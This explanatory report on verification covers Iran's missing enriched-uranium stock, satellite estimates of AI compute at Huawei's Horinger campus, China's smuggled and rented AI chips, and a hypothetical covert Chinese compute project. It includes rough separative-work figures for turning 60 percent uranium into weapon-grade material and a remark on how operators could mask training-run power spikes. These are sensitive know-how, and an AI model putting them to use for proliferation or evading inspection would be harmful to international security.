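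Inspectors could still detect changes inside the plants. In January 2023 they found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges at Fordow without telling them. Their samples contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent, which Iran attributed to "unintended fluctuations", as Dawn reported. The particles showed that the centrifuges had briefly enriched uranium well above 60 percent, but not that Iran had collected any of it. The IAEA later said it had no further questions about the particles.

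### The missing uranium

Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had more than 18,400 centrifuges in the underground hall at Natanz and about 700 in a pilot plant above ground, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*. The pilot plant and Fordow made Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency still used this figure in its 1 September 2026 report and said it could not determine the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

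The 440.9 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Most of the work of enriching it to weapon grade was already done. With the standard formula for separative work, one significant quantity at 90 percent takes

from natural uranium: about 5,400 separative work units

from 60 percent uranium: about 62 separative work units

The second figure assumes the waste still contains 20 percent uranium-235. A single group of 164 centrifuges, each as good as the P-2, could do 62 units of work in about four weeks, not counting setup time. If the group used space and power at the same rate as Habib's plant, it would occupy about 80 square meters and draw 33 kilowatts. A hidden plant that started from this stock could therefore be much smaller than one that started from natural uranium, and it would not need a conversion plant, which Kemp's detectors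 could find.

The uranium is easy to move. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use, the whole stock would take up about 130 liters, less than a bathtub holds. Iran would have to divide it among small containers to prevent a chain reaction, but a few trucks could carry them.

Analysts can still watch the places where the uranium may be. In March 2026 Grossi said the IAEA believed a significant amount of it was in the tunnels at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes an image from 20 November 2025 in which one tunnel entrance appeared open, behind new barriers that would block a cruise missile. The visible work at Fordow and Natanz was mainly damage assessment, cleanup and protection. The institute judged that Iran's enrichment program was still significantly set back.

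That judgment assumes that Iran has no working plant out of sight. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing started, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June. In November 2026 the IAEA told member states that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels, but one senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and status remained unknown.

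Iran told the agency that month that talks about monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack, as the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also said it would resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed.

If inspectors return, they can weigh and sample whatever uranium Iran shows them. But 42 kilograms at 60 percent enrichment, less than a tenth of the stock, is one significant quantity. If that much were missing, Iran could say the bombing had buried or scattered it, and the inspectors would have to dig through the ruins to check.

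## Huawei's Horinger campus: reading an AI data center from orbit

The small centrifuge plant that Habib described would draw about 200 kilowatts, little enough to pass for an ordinary workshop. The computers at Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, can draw an estimated 170 megawatts, 850 times as much, and their cooling equipment is visible on the roofs. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to estimate that the campus has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center. The power estimate comes mostly from the images, but converting power to chips depends on sales figures and assumptions.

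### Which buildings hold AI chips

Work on the Horinger campus of Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, began with an official ceremony in October 2023, so nobody had to search for the site. Builders cleared land where villages had stood, in three zones called West, South and North.

The zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but the roofs differ. In an image from 18 August 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the building next to it has no cooling equipment that the analysts could see. The roofs in the South zone carry many more units. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space, so a hall full of them needs far more cooling than the North zone has. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that the North zone was unfinished.

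Cottier and Bye therefore left out the North zone and counted four buildings, numbers 1 and 2 in the West zone and 4 and 5 in the South. Huawei's documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports the idea that much of the campus is for AI, but the documents do not establish what is inside any one building.

### Fans, vapor and parked cars

A finished data center may still be empty, so the analysts looked for signs that each building was running. Many satellite cameras record colors a fraction of a second apart. A roof stays in the same place in each color's image, but a turning fan blade moves between images and leaves colored "ghosts" in the combined picture.

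Water vapor is another sign. Evaporative cooling towers remove heat by evaporating some of their water, and in cold air the vapor condenses into a visible cloud. On a warm, dry day, a tower running at high load may produce no visible cloud, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the tower is idle.

Epoch AI's log for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, lists the main observations and the campus's estimated capacity on each date.

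| Date of image | What the analysts saw | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; 2 and 5 still shells | 0 | 0 |
| 11 June 2025 | Fans turning on Building 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapor above Building 1; a crane over Building 4 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Fans turning on Building 4; cars parked in front | 87 | 41,000 |
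| 18 August 2026 | Fans turning on Building 5; Building 6 under construction | 170 | 81,000 |

These are the dates of the images, and a building may have started operating weeks earlier. Building 1 could have started at any time between late February and June 2025. The parked cars show only that staff are on the site, as the Federation of American Scientists points out about vehicles at data centers generally. Turning fans are better evidence, but a crew might also run them to test the cooling system before the servers arrive.

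Building 2 had shown no sign of operation by August. In September a local government announced that the builders had filed the building's completion papers. Epoch AI allows three months after that for installing servers and expects the building to start operating around 22 December 2026, which would bring the campus to 216 megawatts and 104,000 H100-equivalents.

### From cooling towers to megawatts

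Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment sets a limit on how much power the computers can draw for long. Epoch AI worked out from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The next steps are

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

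total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is somewhat above 1 because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its computers' power. The analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others unless they have better information.

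The best published check on the first step is the Google building in Omaha, where the model gives the seven cooling towers, with fans 5.5 meters across, a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

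48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but both are for cooling capacity, which lies between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the computers in the building could draw between 175 and 210 megawatts.

Omaha is also one of only two cases in which the analysts knew the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were nearly exact in both. Elsewhere they compared the model with less direct evidence, such as the number of chips at a site, and its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. The errors were larger before the analysts tuned the model on the same reference data, so some of this agreement is a result of the tuning. According to the product specifications, a unit's true capacity could be as little as half or as much as double the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it.

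The model estimates the IT power of the four Horinger buildings at 286 megawatts. If its usual error of up to a factor of 1.4 applies there, the true figure is probably between about 200 and 400 megawatts.

Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and calculated a power use of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much power. They might well have believed a result that was only 50 percent too high.

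The model does not work at all for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

Analysts can catch such errors by checking other documents. At Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI has a data center, they compared estimates of total power from six sources, including the substations, gas turbines and cooling units. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147. They have fewer ways to check Horinger. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists regulatory filings among its sources, but the entry for Horinger does not.

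### From megawatts to chips

The cooling could support 286 megawatts if all four buildings were full. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That gives 216 megawatts for the four buildings, including 170 for the three that are running. The rate covers the whole district, so Huawei's AI halls could be fuller or emptier. If the three running buildings were full, their computers could draw about 224 megawatts.

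The number of chips then follows from

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads account for other server parts, such as memory and ordinary processors, and for the rest of the building's computing equipment. The formula also depends on the chip model, which can't be identified from satellite images. Cottier and Bye inferred it from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after it is sold. By this estimate, Building 1 contains a mix of the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, and the other buildings contain only the 910C.

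The result is about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, or one chip for every 1,500 watts of IT power. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C performs about 76% as many operations per second as an H100, so the 910Cs account for about 80,000 of the 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, almost a factor of four. It is wider than the error in the cooling model because it also includes uncertainty about occupancy and chip type. As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the result with Huawei's total sales of the 910C, which had reached 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Horinger would account for about 11 percent of them. That share is plausible for one of the company's main sites, but half or twice that share would be plausible too.

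A wrong guess about the chip matters more as chips improve. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028, IT power at Google's Omaha site will rise by two thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while computing capacity will rise 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who counted only cooling units would miss most of that growth in capacity.

### The comparison with Colossus 2

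SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, which would be roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2's IT power as 946 megawatts, only 5.6 times Horinger's.

Horinger needs about 2,100 watts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs about 830, because the two sites use different chips. Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 chips each perform like about 2.5 H100s, or more than three 910Cs. Comparing the sites by their cooling towers alone would therefore understate the gap in computing capacity by a factor of 2.5. The order of the largest American sites also depends on the measure. The Amazon data center that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle has 1,037 megawatts of power, more than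 Colossus 2, but less computing capacity.

Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have only an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, so a large error in the estimate would not change the main conclusion. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a fifth AI building opens. An unconfirmed report mentions as many as 50 buildings in the long run.

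It is less certain that Horinger represents China's best. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. One of them, also in Inner Mongolia, may exceed it by more than that, since Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts it at 123,000 H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes a much larger project by the Chinese developer Z.ai at an undisclosed location. According to the article, there are probably not enough Chinese chips to fill it, since China can build a one-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips. From above, a well-cooled shell with few chips would look like a full one until somebody checked whether it was running.

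### How much of the world's compute is on the map

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. It gets this figure by comparing the capacity at the sites it knows with that of all the chips manufacturers have sold. A year earlier the share was about 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

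The analysts usually start from a news story, a permit or a company announcement. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that they recognized from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have sometimes found sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they found one belonging to Amazon and another to Microsoft.

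This way of searching favors countries with a local press and public permits, and most of the sites in the database are American. It also favors large sites, even though many smaller ones, under 100 megawatts, could together hold a lot of chips. No one has examined most of China's data centers as closely as Horinger. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 1,000 facilities of all kinds in China, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and note that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

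### Checking announcements at Ajman and Colossus

Images are more reliable for checking a claim about a known site. In October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground on its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, and the Federation of American Scientists confirmed this. A free image with a resolution of only ten meters, taken the day before the announcement, shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image taken a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a road.

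Khazna also said that the data center would be running by the third quarter of 2025. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and the images soon made that date look impossible. The company's claim in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete looks equally implausible. The last available image before the claim was taken 18 days earlier, so in principle the builders could have finished the structures in between, but images from late May and June show them still laying what look like concrete slabs. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In the same statement it moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

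At Colossus, xAI's older data center in Memphis, a photographer on a specially arranged flight on 31 March 2025 took pictures of 35 gas turbines, 20 more than xAI had permits for. Gas turbines are easy to tell from backup generators because they are larger and have round exhaust stacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company removed the extra turbines after public complaints and received approval for 15 permanent ones in July. A satellite image from 19 October shows 12.

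The count was useful because the rule was also about the number of turbines. Power is harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus range from about 200 to 500 megawatts. That range includes the published figure of 300, but a site with much less or much more power would also fit it.

### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of compute, because analysts can hardly determine from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that satellite images cannot show the chips, but replies that they still provide an independent check on construction and a rough estimate of capacity.

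Horinger supports most of what Heim and Pilz said about chips, since the analysts took both the type and the number of chips from sales estimates. Heim and Pilz's doubt about power now looks too strong. The analysts could estimate the most power the computers can draw, and the bare roofs of the North zone helped them distinguish probable AI halls from ordinary ones, but they could not tell how much power the computers were using on any given day.

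Thermal images might narrow that gap. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026 after HotSat-1 failed, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The fans at Omaha are wider than that, so an analyst may be able to see which towers are warm. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says the company can often detect a data center starting up days or weeks before any announcement. SatVu also advertises the service as independent of weather, although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu has talked of a future group of satellites that could photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

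Heat is still only a rough guide to power. An evaporative cooling tower gives off much of its heat as water vapor, so its temperature does not rise in proportion to the load. Analysts also cannot distinguish AI from other computing by heat alone. One of the images SatVu used to advertise HotSat-1, which Payload reproduced, showed heat from a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas.

The user is often just as hard to identify. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as the chip owner and user at VNET's site in Inner Mongolia, but marks both entries as speculative. It also marks Google DeepMind's use of Omaha as speculative, though the owner there is not in doubt.

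A data center's power use can sometimes reveal that it is training an AI model. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, thousands of chips started and stopped together, and the data center's power use jumped by tens of megawatts at once, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A meter at the site could record these jumps, but a satellite that takes one thermal picture as it passes could not. An operator could hide the jumps from the meter by adding servers to the job gradually, with a small loss in performance.

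## Counting China's AI chips: is there an equivalent of fissile material?

Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents are a small part of the computing capacity available to Chinese companies. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the total at about 2.8 million, including chips they rent abroad. Advanced chips are even harder to make than fissile material, and Baker would inspect them in much the same way. But companies use millions of them for ordinary business, and training a model of a given ability takes fewer each year.

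### Five properties of fissile material

Fissile material is a chokepoint because no nuclear weapon works without it, it is hard to make, it is radioactive, it has few other uses, and physics sets the amount a bomb needs. AI chips share only some of these properties.

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Indispensable | Every nuclear weapon contains it | Training a large model takes many, but a developer can rent them, and a copied model needs no new training |
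| Hard to make | Takes a reactor and reprocessing plant, or an enrichment plant | One company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones |
| Radioactive | Emits radiation and leaves traceable dust | Give off only heat, and only while running |
| Little used elsewhere | Mainly research and naval reactors, and some power reactor fuel | Millions in commercial use |
| Amount set by physics | Kilograms per bomb | Falls as algorithms improve |

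An inspector can find a particle of uranium on a wall and tell from its isotopes how it was produced. A chip in a crate emits no signal to detect, and only its serial number distinguishes it from others of the same model. Counting chips therefore depends on trade and company records, or on a registry if states agree to keep one.

Chips also lose their importance much faster than plutonium does. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the plutonium that North Korea may have hidden in 1989 still affects estimates of its stock. The computing power of newly sold AI chips, however, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the chips sold in 2028 would have about 39 times the computing power of those sold in 2024, and any chips analysts missed in 2024 would hardly matter.

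### Adding up China's chips

Aqib Zakaria, who made the ChinaTalk estimate, added up chips from four sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 7 |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3 |
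| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.7 |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Almost half of these imports, measured in H100-equivalents, are H20s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it may be better than an H100 for inference, so the count understates its value for running models. The count also leaves out the more powerful H200 because orders for it were still unconfirmed. The US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

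Huawei accounts for only about half of the chips from Chinese companies but more than three quarters of their computing power. The dies in its chips, which are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, may have come from outside China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, writes that the Taiwanese company TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. Zakaria counts 600,000 Ascend 910B chips, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two each. Those chips contain 1.9 million dies in total, so TSMC could have made all of them.

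The chips inside China total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data and gives a similar share, estimating that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The second estimate is only a partial check on the first, because Zakaria took many of his figures from Epoch AI.

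In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two did not compare notes until they had finished. But Corvino admits he guessed a lot, and two estimates this uncertain could easily agree by luck.

### Smuggled chips

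The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls. Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000.

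Zakaria extended this estimate to 2025 with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a value for each unknown from a range that Zakaria considered plausible, calculated the total, and repeated this 200,000 times. The median for 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents until US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion. That indictment raised the median by 30 percent, to 312,000. Zakaria counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100, although about a third of the chips in CNAS's model were older and weaker.

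Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways, one starting with chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and the other with dealers who sell them in China. The diversion allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nine tenths of these are in two cases, the Supermicro case and that of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. IAEA inspectors look for missing nuclear material in much the same way. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 chips went to China.

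Journalists and prosecutors discover only part of the trade. Epoch AI assumes that they detect between 10 and 80 percent of it, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that half of the allegedly diverted capacity, 141,000 H100-equivalents, really reached China. The total would then be

if they detect 80 percent: 141,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 176,000

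if they detect 25 percent: 141,000 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

if they detect 10 percent: 141,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,410,000

This simple version comes close to Epoch AI's range of 180,000 to 1.6 million diverted chips. Most of the spread therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe.

The calculation from dealers gives 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two calculations into a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than that of either calculation. It may be too narrow, because the two calculations use some of the same press reports and could be wrong in the same direction. Replacing Zakaria's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's would raise the Chinese total only to about 3.05 million.

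Customs records provide separate evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion in servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 100,000 chips. However, trade statistics rarely match exactly, and the records do not show which servers contained AI chips.

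In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a much higher estimate. They write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If those chips use as much power per H100-equivalent as the ones at Colossus 2, they amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than the top of Epoch AI's range. The estimate is also more recent, from late 2026. Part of the evidence is the price of servers from Indonesia and Malaysia, which averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. But their company, SemiAnalysis, sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check the total.

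### Rented chips

The estimate for smuggled chips has the widest range relative to its size, but rented capacity is probably the least certain part of the count. A smuggled server has to cross a border, where it may leave a customs record. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, only data moves, and the cloud company may be the only outsider that knows about it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

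Zakaria estimated the size of known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered projects. There is little evidence for what the multiplier should be. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would tell him. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. The top of Zakaria's range is only a fifth of that.

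Chinese companies seem able to use distant chips for large training runs. Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in sending data back and forth, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other, and the developer can collect the weights at the end. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home.

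A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may reduce this kind of rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. One unit is a trillion operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100, with about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has 16,000 units:

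12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

To stay below the limit, a cloud company has to know who its customers are and how much they use, which could also make the total easier to estimate. But customers can use other companies to conceal their identities. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed itself has a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China.

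Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Zakaria puts the share at 52 percent.

### The case for chips as a chokepoint

China's difficulty in making its own AI chips is the best argument for treating them like fissile material. TSMC depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and export controls keep the most advanced of these machines out of China. According to Epoch AI, the best process at the Chinese manufacturer SMIC fits half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and SMIC is unlikely to catch up this decade. No known chipmaker has found an easy way to do without these machines, whereas nearly any state may be able to build a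 basic centrifuge.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit. It consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them, but the dies would be of little use without HBM.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. Because of the shortage, half will use a slower type of memory, about 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Together they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's expected 23 million. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

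How strictly the United States enforces its controls could therefore matter a lot. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. With strict controls on smuggling, renting and H200 sales, the United States would have 5 to 17 times as much in 2030, depending on how quickly Chinese production grows. If it instead let Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers, it would have 3 to 5 times as much.

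### The case against

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. It argues that AI has no such input, because the dominance of TSMC and ASML is temporary and export controls give China a strong reason to replace both companies. On this view, controls can delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it.

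Another problem is the number of chips in ordinary use. Finding separated plutonium in most countries would be alarming because they have none, whereas AI chips are in data centers around the world, serving all kinds of customers. Concentrated ownership makes the count somewhat easier, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of global AI compute. The rest still comes to as much as 6 million H100-equivalents.

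A more basic difference is that AI models can be copied. A state needs new fissile material for every bomb, but once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the weights at almost no cost. A state that steals a model, or downloads one its developer has published, doesn't need the chips used to train it. The state still needs chips to run the model, so a shortage limits how widely it can use the copy.

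### A limit that weakens every year

The IAEA can use the same significant quantities for decades because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. A limit on compute would become outdated quickly because algorithms are becoming more efficient. Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware*, a compilation with data up to mid-2025, reports that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

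Suppose that a treaty requires inspections of every training run above 10²⁶ operations. After t years, the same capability takes only

10²⁶ ÷ 2.8ᵗ operations

A 90-day training run at the limit takes about 16,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. The table shows how many H100s could train an equally capable model in 90 days as algorithms improve.

| Years after the treaty | Efficiency doubles every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
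|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 8,900 | 5,700 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 2,000 | 580 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 710 | 110 |

In the middle case, a developer could three years later train the model with less than a twentieth of the compute that triggers an inspection. If bomb design improved that fast, the significant quantity of plutonium would fall from 8 kilograms to about 350 grams. The treaty's members could lower the compute limit every year, but they would have to agree on a rate of progress that is hard to measure, and inspectors would have to visit many more ordinary companies.

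The count of China's chips is also far too rough for a limit of this size. The low and high estimates differ by 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for almost 190 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. By comparison, the estimate of North Korea's plutonium was uncertain by about 8 kilograms either way, or one significant quantity.

Supporters of chip controls can reply that the most capable models still need enormous amounts of compute. Developers of leading models benefit from better algorithms too, and they have used them to build better models rather than to save chips. McGuire puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If the largest run takes 16,000 H100s for 90 days when the treaty begins, three years later it would take

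16,000 × 4.2³ ≈ 1.2 million H100s

That is slightly more than Colossus 2 has, and about two thirds of all the capacity inside China by Zakaria's count. Assembling that many chips would require a huge order, a huge building or both.

This reply works if the aim is to know whether a rival can keep up with the best models, but not if the concern is a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus. Once a leading model has that ability, the number of chips needed to reproduce it keeps falling, and a few hundred chips would be much easier to divert to a secret site than 16,000. *AI Frontiers* adds that if slightly older open models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, states will have less reason to gather large numbers of restricted chips.

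## Could a state hide a large AI project?

A few hundred chips would fit in a storeroom, but a state that wanted to compete secretly with the leading AI developers would need hundreds of thousands. No such project has come to light, and the most detailed example is hypothetical. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China slow down AI development together. In one branch of the story, China keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of the deal, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million at that point, and runs them in secret under a hydroelectric dam.

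### How much China could divert

The forecasters offer the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the deal, which does not depend on trust, both governments take control of new chips at the factories, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centers that the other side can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team estimates the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would be 3 million H100-equivalents, six times what the hidden project uses and slightly more than the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies have today.

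In a supplement on covert projects, the team assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. According to the result a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, three times the amount in the story.

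These estimates leave out the chance that the United States might find the project later. The forecasters are very confident that no covert project would survive until 2040, partly because they expect reliable lie detectors and better ways of auditing AI by then. They still consider detection very likely without those inventions, but they are less sure. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they say they remain substantially uncertain.

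### The power it would need

Huawei's Horinger campus needs about 2,100 watts of IT power for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, the hidden project would need

500,000 × 2,100 watts ≈ 1,050 megawatts

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart use a figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1,300 watts each. That gives

500,000 × 1,300 watts = 650 megawatts

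The first result is higher because Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. With the newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, the project would need only about 415 megawatts, and chips will probably be more efficient by 2029. But a secret Chinese project might have to use Chinese chips, and it would also need power for cooling. If the whole site used 1.4 times as much power as its computers, the 1,050 megawatts would rise to almost 1,500.

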